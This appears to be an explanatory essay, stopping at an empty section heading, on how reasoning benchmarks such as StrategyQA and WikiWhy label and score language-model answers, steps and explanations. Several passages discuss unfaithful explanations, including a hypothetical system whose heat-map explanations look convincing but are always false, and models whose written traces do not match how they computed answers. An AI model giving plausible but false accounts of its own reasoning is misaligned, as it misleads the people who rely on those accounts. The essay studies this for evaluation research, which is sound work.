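# Proxy labels for reasoning and explanation in language models, and whether their ground truth has any ground

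## What a reasoning benchmark measures when reasoning cannot be seen

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to test how well a language model reasons. Each problem has a label, the response that counts as correct. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the label records something else, such as a yes/no answer or a list of steps. Researchers disagree about which of these they can treat as ground truth.

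*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a featured example in StrategyQA, a benchmark of 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording does not give away the steps needed to answer them. A benchmark could score at least four things about a model's response to that question.

For the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the easiest part to score is the answer, "no", which a program can check by comparing two words. A benchmark could also score the steps: when did Aristotle live, when was the laptop invented, and was it invented before he died? A list of single-step questions that together suffice to answer a harder one is called a decomposition, and StrategyQA has one for every question.

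A benchmark could instead score an explanation, a sentence or two on why the answer is "no". Benchmarks usually compare it with a reference explanation that an annotator (a person hired to label data) wrote beforehand. *WikiWhy* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) collected reference explanations for more than 9,000 questions about causes and effects. Steps and explanations can look alike, but they answer different questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates how-questions from why-questions and ranks why-questions as harder, because answering them requires explaining why one thing happened rather than another. A decomposition shows how to reach "no", while a good explanation also shows what would have to be different for the answer to be "yes".

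The last candidate is a prediction about a related case, in which the question is about a wax tablet instead of a laptop. Greeks already had wax tablets for writing in Aristotle's day, so a model that compared dates the first time should no longer rule it out. A model that answers "no" whenever an ancient name appears next to a word that sounds like electronics, such as "tablet", will still answer "no".

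### Constructs, proxies and two ways for a label to fail

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out the social-science vocabulary for this situation for computer scientists. A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the reasoning behind an answer. A proxy label is an observed label that researchers use in place of the construct, as when they use a person's income to represent socioeconomic status. Ground truth means the labels that researchers treat as correct when they score a model on a benchmark, whether or not those labels are accurate. Every ground truth for reasoning consists of proxy labels.

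Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height, which is easy to see. Let h be a person's true height and let the nth measurement be h + εₙ, where εₙ is its error. The average of many measurements approaches h if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but if they lean one way, it approaches a wrong value, however many measurements are taken. Jacobs and Wallach cite Toma and colleagues, who found errors of this second kind on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height and men overstate it by more.

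Real systems have failed on both reliability and validity. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York City teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. That is a failure of reliability, since his teaching can hardly have changed that much. American healthcare programmes for patients with complex conditions looked for those with the greatest need, but their software used the cost of care as a proxy for need, which is a failure of validity. Cost records can be perfectly repeatable, but patients with poor access to care have lower costs at the same level of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that one such model passed over Black patients as a result.

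For reasoning benchmarks, the second kind of failure is harder to catch. Contamination (test questions that leak into a model's training data) and annotators' mistakes damage the benchmark as an instrument, and researchers can audit for them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, points out that the goal is a reliable estimate of a capability, not a reliable benchmark. It also raises the possibility that many separate benchmarks of mathematical reasoning will average out one another's faults. As the height example shows, this works only if the faults do not all bias scores in the same direction. If every benchmark scores only final answers, and models can reach those answers by shortcuts, adding more benchmarks does not help.

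Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 18.5% targeted reasoning, 81.3% were scored at least partly by exact matching against a stored answer, and 40.7% were scored only that way. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, a large share of benchmark makers evidently treated a proxy as a measure of the construct without arguing for it.

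### Three things that "reasoning" can refer to

The phrase "the reasoning behind an answer" has three meanings, and a label that is good for one can be useless for another.

Reasoning can mean a sound route from facts to an answer. Such a route belongs to the problem and exists whether or not anyone has followed it, and a competent outsider can check it without knowing who produced it. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask that each step be correct under the rules of its domain and that the steps fit with one another and with the conclusion. They call this property "validity", but "soundness" is safer because "validity" can be confused with the validity of a measurement.

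Reasoning can also mean the computation inside a model that produced the output, which is much harder for an outsider to judge. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a test question in which Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A learned association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right option. A careful annotator could write out a valid chain of inferences for the same question, but the model might have used none of them.

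A third meaning of reasoning is the process inside a person. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reasoning in this sense. A model must predict what a particular person thinks about a policy and how new information would change that person's mind. In a sample interview about zoning, the participant opposes denser housing for fear of crime and recalls buses too full to board. Any gaps in this argument do not affect the label, because the benchmark needs a record of the participant's reasons, good or bad.

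The decomposition of the Aristotle question is an excellent, sound route to the answer, but it is only a guess at a model's computation, since a model can get to "no" without using any dates. It is not much of a record of human thought either. Most people who hear the question probably see at once that the answer is no, without working through the steps. The workers who wrote StrategyQA's decompositions already had the answer and the facts that the question's author had in mind, and their task was to write the steps that someone would need.

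### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" distinguish the first two meanings when an explanation is being tested. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

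They describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but always false. The system explains each decision with a heat-map of the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the decisions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their own work improves. The explanations look plausible on the correct decisions, but even there they are false, because the highlighted words had no part in any decision. The system would still score well in a study that measured only how well users performed.

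Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell whether the explanation matched the model's workings, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out labels that people write in advance, and wrong answers show why. Suppose a model is asked whether Aristotle used a laptop and answers "yes". The reference explanation supports "no", so it cannot be the true account of why this model answered "yes". A model that produced the reference text here would be giving a false account of how it reached its answer.

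This is a strong argument against one use of annotators' explanations, but not against the other, since a reference explanation can still help show whether a model can give a correct account of the world. Ruling out human judges also does not provide a better measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, notes that researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies too. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

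### Why not simply compare the steps?

A reasoning trace is the series of written or spoken steps that a person or model produces on the way to an answer. Even when a model's trace is available, checking whether it matches a reference trace is a poor test, because a question can have many valid strategies and people can phrase the same strategy in many ways. Geva and colleagues encountered both problems while collecting their data.

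The question of whether Aristotle used a laptop can be answered by at least three routes. One compares his dates with the laptop's. Another notes that a laptop needs a charged battery, and nobody in the fourth century BC could charge one. A third asks what items Aristotle used and whether a laptop was among them. Geva and colleagues steered their workers away from the third route, though its logic is sound, because Wikipedia, their source of evidence, has no inventory of his belongings. Exact comparison with the dates route would mark the other two as wrong, along with a model that took the dates route but wrote "portable computer" instead of "laptop".

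How often reasoning paths differ depends on the problem. When Geva and colleagues gave each of 50 questions to two workers, both followed the same path on 44 of them. This somewhat supports comparing steps by meaning, if not by wording, but some of the agreement may arise because the task supplied both workers with the facts that the question's writer had written down. The questions also take only about three steps each, and longer problems leave more room to diverge.

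Exact comparison can also err in the other direction, by giving full marks for reasoning that never took place. A model that has learned the usual form of such traces can reproduce one while computing its answer in some other way.

Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Nwadike and colleagues use this to argue against scoring answers alone, because a correct answer does not show which route the model took, or whether it took one at all. The same problem affects scoring a trace by its similarity to a single reference, since a sound trace may take a different route. They prefer to check each step, by verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker, which allows for unfamiliar routes. This method tests only for soundness, and it works only where the domain has rules to check against, so it cannot establish, for example, why someone opposes an apartment block.

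### A citation that joins two sides of a dispute

HugAgent, by Li and colleagues, scores models on two observable proxies for a person's reasoning: the person's current beliefs and how those beliefs change with new evidence. Li and colleagues had long interviews in which people reasoned aloud, but they chose not to ask models to reproduce them, remarking that the proxy targets "avoid requiring exact trace imitation". In support, they cite StrategyQA, WikiWhy and *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) as earlier "proxy-label benchmarks".

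The first two fit the description, but the third contains no benchmark. In it, Guerdan and colleagues critique proxy labels and give a causal framework for working out how a label can differ systematically from the outcome that people care about. They call this difference target variable bias and trace it to five sources. They study software that predicts outcomes to support human decisions, for instance in medicine or child welfare, and explicitly exclude tasks that rely on generative models.

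This is a minor citation error, and "cf." signals only a comparison, but the grouping obscures a real disagreement. StrategyQA and *WikiWhy* supply proxy labels, while *Ground(less) Truth* gives reasons to distrust labels of that general kind. Giving up exact imitation deals with the problem of many routes and many wordings. It does not address Guerdan and colleagues' objection, because a stance on a ten-point scale can also differ systematically from the thinking that led to it. Their objection was framed for predictions about patients and families, and their paper does not settle whether it carries over to benchmarks of reasoning.

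There are four main views about what can serve as ground truth. Geva and colleagues and Ho and colleagues rely on annotators, assuming that a careful outsider can write down a sound line of reasoning or a good explanation. Li and colleagues rely on people's own accounts of their beliefs and reasons, because an annotator who labels someone else's interview can offer only "third-party interpretation". Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, build the ground truth into the task. The model must detect whether a passage answers a question, so the sentence containing the answer has to be the one that matters. Nwadike and colleagues would test a trace against behaviour by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

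## StrategyQA and the scoring of answers and steps

The first argument for annotators' labels is their cost. Geva and colleagues paid $4 for each complete StrategyQA example (the question, its answer, its decomposition and passages of evidence), or roughly $11,000 for all 2,780. After that, anyone can score a model's yes/no answers with a few lines of code, and two laboratories that use the same questions can compare their results. Nobody has to judge whether an explanation is good enough, as they would with free-text explanations like those in WikiWhy. Scoring the answer also lets a model reach it by any line of reasoning. If the question is whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model that answers no because he had no way to charge one gets the same credit as a model that compares dates.

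The other annotations can help show where a model fails. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) tested UnifiedQA, an off-the-shelf question-answering model, on StrategyQA. It got 58.95% right from the questions alone, and 90.83% when it also had the facts that the question writers had recorded. This model evidently had more trouble finding the facts than drawing a conclusion from them, though the comparison overstates this difference a little because the writers' facts also reveal the strategy. Whole Wikipedia passages helped much less. *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (2022) reports that a StrategyQA model reached only 68% even when it had retrieved all the annotated evidence.

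### What makes a strategy question

Geva and colleagues set four requirements. A question must be multi-step, meaning it breaks down into at least two single-step questions, each of which is either something to look up or a logical operation on earlier answers. It must also be implicit, meaning its wording does not reveal the steps. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" is multi-step but explicit, because the wording makes it clear that you need two speeds and a comparison. "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" is implicit, because the easy way to answer it is to think about climate, which the question doesn't mention. As a rule of thumb, a question is implicit if writing out its steps requires new content words.

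A question is feasible if Wikipedia contains the evidence for every step. "Does Justin Bieber own a Zune?" is not feasible, because Wikipedia has no list of his possessions. Finally, the answer must be definite, or at least very likely. That excludes "Are hamburgers considered a sandwich?" but allows "Does wood conduct electricity?" because the answer is generally no, even though damp wood can conduct.

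Two StrategyQA authors checked 100 questions against the first two requirements. They judged 95.5% to be multi-step, 82% to be implicit, and 81% to be both. About a fifth of the benchmark therefore does not test what it was designed to test, although many of those questions still need several steps.

### How the questions were made

Each writer, hired through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, saw one term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", with a short description and the answer their question should have. A single term leaves writers little to copy, whereas writers given a whole paragraph tend to reuse its words, and a model can exploit the overlap. Geva and colleagues used 1,799 terms and accepted at most five questions on each. The writers also recorded the facts needed to answer each question.

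Eight language models then attempted every new question. Five were fixed, and the pipeline rejected a question if at least four of them answered it correctly. Geva and colleagues retrained the other three after every thousand questions, on the questions collected so far, and the pipeline also rejected a question if all three answered it correctly. The retraining was meant to catch the question writers' habits. If writers kept asking whether ancient people used modern gadgets, the retrained models would learn to answer "no" and the pipeline would start rejecting such questions.

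The filter rejected 3,305 questions, more than half of those written. If eight models had answered by independent coin flips, it would still have rejected about 29% of questions, so some hard questions were probably rejected by chance. A question whose recorded answer is wrong is also more likely to pass, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

The workers next broke each question into steps. They did this before anyone looked for evidence, so that the steps would not simply follow the passages. They also named a Wikipedia page where they expected to find each answer, which discouraged steps that nobody could look up. They marked 55 of the 2,835 questions as having an incorrect answer, and Geva and colleagues dropped those, leaving 2,780. Three other workers then separately searched Wikipedia for paragraphs to support each step.

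In all, 29 people wrote questions, 19 decomposed them and 54 matched evidence. The six people who wrote the test questions wrote none of the training questions, so a model cannot raise its test score by learning one writer's habits.

### One decomposition, step by step

For the question "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", the decomposition has four steps, each of which builds on the one before. In substance, they ask:

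1. Which type of battery is in the car?
2. What material is that battery made from?
3. At what temperature does that material melt?
4. Can a microwave get that hot?

For an older Prius, which has a nickel–metal hydride battery, step 1 gives the battery type, step 2 gives nickel, among other materials, and step 3 gives nickel's melting point, about 1,455 °C. Step 4 needs a fact about microwaves and a comparison. The question is implicit because it doesn't contain the words "material" or "temperature".

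These steps are sensible but leave a lot unspecified. Many newer Priuses have lithium-ion batteries. Any battery contains several materials with different melting points, and a microwave oven has no single temperature, because how hot things get depends on what is inside. A model that raised these points would be reasoning more carefully than the annotator, but it would lose marks when compared with the annotator's list. Geva and colleagues' reviewers found no logical flaws in a sample of 100 decompositions, but a list without logical flaws can still depend on a generous reading.

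### How far annotators agreed

When two workers decomposed the same 50 questions, their last steps always returned the same answer, even in the six pairs that followed different reasoning paths. Reviewers found that 83% of sampled decompositions used a real strategy, and most of the rest were for questions that were already explicit. They also judged that 11% might depend on already knowing the answer, as the workers did, which makes those decompositions poor models of how someone would find it.

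Agreement on evidence was lower. Geva and colleagues divided the number of paragraphs that two workers both chose by the number that either chose, so a score of 1 means identical choices and 0 means no overlap. The average was 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for the pages they came from. An example from the Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, helps explain why. To find how deep sunlight reaches in a sea, one worker picked a paragraph from the page "Deep sea", while two picked a paragraph from "Photic zone". Both pages are reasonable places to look, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

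New workers supported this reading, accepting the evidence for 93% of 217 sampled steps by majority vote. The rate was lower for whole questions, since every step needs support. Experts found one worker's paragraphs sufficient for 79 of 100 questions.

### The human score and the first models

The human accuracy of 87% comes from 100 questions that Geva and colleagues answered themselves, with access to Wikipedia and the option of revealing the decomposition, which they used for 14% of the questions. They searched only 1.25 times per question on average. Of the 13 errors, ten came from difficulty in finding evidence and three from ambiguous questions. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%. The figure describes experts who knew the benchmark well, not the general public, and Geva and colleagues note that machines might beat it by searching better.

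The StrategyQA abstract gives the best baseline as about 66%, but in the paper's detailed results the best model without help from annotators scored 63.6%. Always answering "no" would score 53.9%. A model that saw only the question scored the same as one that also retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Giving the model the annotated passages raised accuracy to 70.7%, and adding the annotated decomposition raised it to 72.0%.

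They also trained a model to write decompositions, and judged the results partly by reading them. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", the model proposed finding the sea's maximum depth, finding how deep a lifeboat can dive, and comparing the two. The steps are in a logical order, but they wrongly assume that lifeboats dive. When they used the model's steps as search queries, they found 19.5% of the annotated paragraphs, compared with 17.4% using the question alone and 28.2% using the annotators' steps.

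The public leaderboard at the Allen Institute for AI instead uses SARI, a metric from research on text simplification that rewards adding, deleting and keeping the same words as a reference does. As of December 2023, the top entries had scored 55%. A word-based score like this can reward the lifeboat plan for its familiar phrasing and penalise a good plan that uses different steps.

### How little a yes/no answer reveals

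Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share q of the questions and flips a coin on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and half of the others, so its accuracy is

accuracy = q + (1 − q)/2

which rearranges to q = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 66% fits q = 32%, and 87% fits q = 74%. At 66%, slightly more than half of the correct answers (34 out of every 66) are lucky guesses, and the score gives no hint of which ones. Yes/no questions are especially bad in this respect. If each question had four options, 66% would fit q = 55%.

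The calculation assumes that sound reasoning always reaches the recorded answer, that a model is right half the time when its reasoning is unsound, and that every question falls cleanly into one of these two groups. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, so the table shows the values of q that fit each accuracy when unsound reasoning leads to the right answer more than half the time.

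| How often unsound answers are right | q at 66% accuracy | q at 87% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (coin flip) | 32% | 74% |
| 53.9% (always "no") | 26% | 72% |
| 63.6% (the model that saw only the question) | 7% | 64% |

The last row is pessimistic because the question-only model may have done some reasoning of its own. Still, a score of 66% is compatible with almost no sound reasoning. Label errors, on the other hand, can make a score understate the amount of sound reasoning. If sound reasoning reached the recorded answer only 94% of the time, a score of 87% would fit q = 84%.

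The human test offers a rough check on the coin-flip calculation. The authors wrote a short explanation with each answer, and 86% of these explanations matched the strategy in the decomposition, well above the calculated 74%. The calculation leaves out the informed guesses that people can often make when they have the right strategy but cannot find one of the facts.

Models have other ways to answer correctly without reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish recalling a text seen in training from associating words and ideas, and argue that practice can turn a reasoning problem into an association problem. A model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to work out the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by association. The same question can therefore test different abilities in different models.

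Geva and colleagues acknowledge that many strategies can be valid. They also acknowledge that answering from relevant passages does not show that a model reasons properly, which was one of their reasons for collecting decompositions.

### Recent scores and the quality of the labels

At least one model has passed the human score. The *question answering on strategyqa* page of OpenCodePapers, a website that collects published results, lists 90.4% for Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023. Several later models have lower scores. Wizwand's *Reasoning on StrategyQA* lists 83.5% for GPT-4 in November 2023, and CodeSOTA's *StrategyQA* lists 82.1% for GPT-4o and 79.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wizwand's *Strategy Question Answering on StrategyQA (Accuracy, Drop, TC2b)* lists 78.89% for Qwen3-32B in June 2026.

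GPT-4o's lower score than PaLM 2's more likely reflects differences in prompts and choice of questions than worse reasoning. These differences weaken the claim that such scores are comparable. The Allen Institute for AI withholds the answers to the 490 official test questions, so researchers often test on questions from the training set instead. He et al. used 229 training questions. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026), a study of small models, reports using "the full test set of 687 examples". These examples probably come from the training set too, since 687 exceeds the official total and is exactly 30% of the 2,290 training questions. The training set's answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may well have seen them.

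As models score higher on StrategyQA, label errors account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Geva and colleagues had experts with web access review 100 of the dataset's answers. The experts agreed with 94, disagreed with two and could not settle four. Based on that small sample, a perfect reasoner would score about 96%.

Even one of the paper's showcase questions has a debatable answer. The recorded answer to "Can one spot helium?" is "no", on the grounds that helium is a gas with no colour, smell or taste. Astronomers first spotted helium in the Sun's spectrum, years before anyone isolated it on Earth, but a model that answers "yes" for that reason is marked wrong.

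### Labelling the steps that a model writes

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, made two mistakes on StrategyQA that show what answer scores miss. One question asks whether Lil Jon's top-ranked Billboard song was a collaboration with a member of The Lox. As He and colleagues report, GPT-3 picked the wrong song, "Get Low" instead of "Yeah", but still reached the correct answer, "no", so answer scoring gives it full credit. Another question asks whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. GPT-3 gave the mountain's height as 3,776 metres and the sea's depth as about 3,741 metres, both close to the true figures, but concluded that the top would not stick out, so it gets no credit.

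One remedy is to have people label the steps a model wrote, instead of comparing them with a reference decomposition. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) does this for three language models' answers to questions from StrategyQA and three other datasets. Annotators judged facts against Wikipedia passages and judged logic separately, assuming the facts were right. So if a model overstates the population of Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California, the conclusion counts as logically correct.

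Only 200 of 1,002 answers were fully correct by this standard. A logical error appeared in 18.5% of answers, while 77.3% contained a factual step that the passages did not fully support. The 77.3% figure overstates the models' mistakes. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand, 21 were true, and the search had often failed to find the right passage. The models they tested are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but it is still hard to tell a false step from an unsupported one.

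Step labels are also less reliable than yes/no answers. Five annotators judged each item, and their agreement was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers because the annotators could not agree on at least one step, so the figures above describe the easier cases. Disagreements about logic often involved calculations, units or unclear references, which are common in ordinary reasoning.

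Later schemes record more about each step. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which studies familiar puzzles, has a category, "Fortuitous Correctness", for a flawed premise that happens to lead to a correct conclusion, as in the Lil Jon answer. In *GRACE* (2026), annotators mark each step as faithful or unfaithful to a source text, explain any error and rate their confidence. They also see the correct answer highlighted on the screen, which may make them more forgiving of steps that lead to it.

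### Correct answers from invalid traces

A program can check steps more consistently than people can when the problem's structure is known. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems whose generator records how every quantity depends on the others. They trained small language models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that need up to 23, with 4,096 problems at each level.

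In one problem, the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. Each manatee there has 18 ilea, the number of manatees is three more than the number of ilea per manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea. That makes 39 organs per manatee, or 16 modulo 23, and 21 × 16 is 14 modulo 23, so the answer is 14. The problem also includes irrelevant information about walruses in an estuary.

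A valid trace defines every quantity before using it, uses exactly the inputs that the generator prescribes at each step, has correct arithmetic, and defines the quantity in question in its last step. The table gives the results for a model trained only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps.

| Operations needed | Accuracy | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
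| 15 | 98.8% | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 58.0% | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

On problems like those in training, a correct answer was excellent evidence that the trace was valid, but on the hardest problems, nearly a third of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Of these 750 invalid traces, 352 did not follow the expected format and 14 broke the rules on definitions. The program found the errors in the other 384 only by comparing the traces with the problem, and nearly all of these had a step that used the wrong quantity.

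The standard for "invalid" is strict. In the manatee problem, a trace fails the check if it adds the number of manatees, rather than the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea. But the problem states that there are as many manatees as salivary glands, so a mathematics teacher would probably accept the substitution. Some of the 384 traces may be sound in this looser sense. The check is also too lenient, because it doesn't test which operation combines the inputs, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

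Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model whose training traces all came from unrelated problems produced no valid traces, but it still answered 81.7% of problems within the training range correctly. Most of these problems can be answered without a trace, since a model trained to give only the answer scored 87.6%. The irrelevant traces did not help, and most of the correct answers were on short problems.

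The results with shuffled traces are more informative. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of sentences in each training trace. On problems with 15 operations, none of the resulting model's traces passed the check, yet it scored 74.9%, compared with 24.7% for the model with no trace. A trace can evidently help a model compute an answer without being a valid derivation of it.

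A trace without unnecessary steps also doesn't show that a model planned its work. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on such traces avoided unnecessary steps 99.9% of the time. A model trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem did so 40.2% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues then kept the text of some problems but asked about a different quantity. The first model sometimes computed steps that only the original question needed. This happened in 3.7% of correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, up from 0.4% with the original question.

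These experiments do not measure faithfulness, since a model may compute an answer correctly but write the steps down badly. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from small models and synthetic problems to frontier systems. The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to StrategyQA, where wrong reasoning is far more likely to reach the right answer because there are only two possible answers instead of 23.

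## WikiWhy and the scoring of explanations against a written reference

StrategyQA's yes/no answers are easy to score but show little about how a model reached them. In WikiWhy, the model instead gets a cause and an effect that a worker found in Wikipedia and must write an explanation of what connects them. In one entry, the cause is that "Hotel California" was longer than the songs radio stations usually played, and the effect is that Don Felder, a guitarist with the Eagles, had doubts about it. The three-sentence reference explanation is that most songs last only three or four minutes, "Hotel California" lasts over six, and people would not want to listen to one song on the radio for that long.

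Ho and colleagues chose this task because a model may know that one thing caused another without understanding how. They define an explanation as a list of sentences S₁, …, Sₖ such that

C ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⊢ E

which means that the cause C and the sentences together logically entail the effect E. Few everyday explanations meet this standard. Someone could accept all three sentences about "Hotel California" and still wonder whether Felder cared about radio play. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that such gaps are unavoidable, because people do not start from axioms and write out every step. The formula is better read as an ideal than as a description of the data.

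### From a Wikipedia passage to an explanation

Ho and colleagues started with Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which have passed a review for verifiability and neutrality, and searched them for phrases such as "because", "due to" and "as a result". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the cause and effect in a passage and turned them into a why-question, with the cause as its answer. The question had to make sense without the passage, so "Why was the river diverted?" would fail because it doesn't identify the river.

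After these pairs were checked, workers wrote the explanations, entering one sentence per box. They could see the passage and a link to the full article, and were instructed not to simply restate that the cause led to the effect. New workers could submit only 20 question-and-answer pairs, or 10 explanations, before someone reviewed their work. Undergraduates also read the explanations in the development and test sets and corrected minor errors.

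WikiWhy has 9,406 entries on 11 topics, 1,005 of them in the test set. The full set contains 14,238 explanation sentences, about 1.5 per entry. Only 36% of entries have two or more sentences, so for most the "chain" from cause to effect has a single link.

The longer explanations come in two forms. In a chain, each sentence leads to the next. One entry explains how coal power led to the loss of 1.4 million working days in Turkey in 2019: burning coal pollutes the air, polluted air makes people ill or kills them, and ill or dead people cannot work. In a set, the sentences together support the link between cause and effect, but none leads to another, as with the facts about the length of "Hotel California" and the length of other songs.

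### Matching sentences

To score an explanation automatically, a program splits it and the reference into sentences and compares every sentence in one with every sentence in the other. It uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity that draws on a language model's representation of each word in context, so different words with similar meanings can match. Two sentences count as a match if they score above 0.64. Precision is the share of the model's sentences that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the model covered. The final score, F1, combines them:

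F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An ordered version of F1 counts only the longest sequence of matches that appears in the same order in both texts. If a model explains the Turkish case with the right three sentences but puts the lost work before the illness, its unordered F1 is 1 but its ordered F1 is 2/3. The lower score is reasonable for a chain. But a model that gives the length of "Hotel California" before the length of other songs also drops to 2/3, although the order of those two facts doesn't matter.

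A more serious problem arises when a good explanation takes another route. Suppose a model writes that radio stations earn money from adverts, that a long song leaves less time for them, and that a song which stations refuse to play is unlikely to become a hit. This is arguably better than the reference, because it gives Felder a reason to worry. A second model copies the reference's two sentences about song lengths and stops there, which adds little to the cause it was given. If the program matches sentences by meaning, the scores are:

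| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts and hits | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Song lengths only | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 |

BERTScore might give the first explanation some credit because both texts mention songs and radio, but that would reflect their shared topic rather than the quality of the reasoning.

### GPT-3's results in 2022

Ho and colleagues also had three undergraduates grade 50 explanations from each setting. An explanation was "correct" if it was complete and satisfying, and "valid" if it made logical sense, whether or not it explained the effect. For the best settings, the students also graded fluency and concision and said whether they preferred the model's explanation or the reference.

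WikiWhy had three tasks. In the answer-only task, a system had to answer the why-question. For this, Ho and colleagues used a search program to find passages and a smaller model to read them, rather than GPT-3. The search program ranked the right passage first 81% of the time, and the answers had a BERTScore of about 0.8 against the recorded answers. In the explain-only task, models received both the cause and the effect. In the answer-and-explain task, they received only the question.

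| Task and system | Unordered F1 | Ordered F1 | Correct, according to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain only, GPT-2 | 0.220 | 0.204 | 10% |
| Explain only, GPT-3 | 0.366 | 0.329 | 66% |
| Answer and explain, GPT-3 alone | 0.094 | 0.087 | 14% |
| Answer and explain, pipeline | 0.231 | 0.215 | 38.7% |

In the pipeline, the search program and the reading model found the answer, and GPT-3 only explained it. The WikiWhy abstract reports the pipeline's 38.7% as GPT-3's score on the whole task, but GPT-3 alone scored 14%. The students still judged 72% of those explanations valid, so many were sensible but started from the wrong cause.

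When GPT-3 had the right cause, 96% of its explanations were valid. A typical failure was to repeat that the cause led to the effect. The students preferred the reference 58% of the time and GPT-3's version 8% of the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is several generations old.

### How well the automatic scores tracked people's judgement

The automatic scores rank the GPT-3 settings in the same order as the students' judgments do, but the rankings differ across models. GPT-2 and the pipeline have almost the same F1, yet the students accepted nearly four times as many explanations from the pipeline as from GPT-2.

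Ho and colleagues defend the automatic score in two steps. They first asked students whether a model's explanation was similar to the reference and whether it was correct, and the two judgements had a correlation of 0.82. They then compared the ordered F1 with the students' similarity judgements and found a correlation of 0.35. If the F1 tracks correctness only through similarity, its correlation with correctness would be about 0.29 (0.35 × 0.82), which is too weak to show whether any particular explanation is good.

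Even these correlations may overstate how well similarity to the reference tracks correctness. The students had the reference in front of them when they judged correctness, and Ho and colleagues used the correlations to help choose the threshold for a match. The figure of 0.82 also comes from models that often explained badly. A bad explanation is usually both wrong and unlike the reference, so a large number of them produces a high correlation. That correlation is weak evidence of how good explanations that differ from the reference are scored, and better models probably write more of those.

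References can also be worse than the text they are used to score. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) found GPT-3's explanations competitive with those crowdworkers wrote for two other datasets. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues on news summaries, in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries but reference-based metrics scored them lower.

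More recent evidence on automatic scores is no more encouraging. *Lexara-RF* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that answer questions about data with text and charts, reports that BERTScore correlates with human judgement at 0.46. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older measures that count shared words and phrases, correlate at only 0.18 and 0.24. Annotators then examined 36 responses on which scores with and without a reference disagreed sharply. Few of these were real errors, and most of the disagreements arose because the task allowed more than one good response.

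### Giving credit for another route

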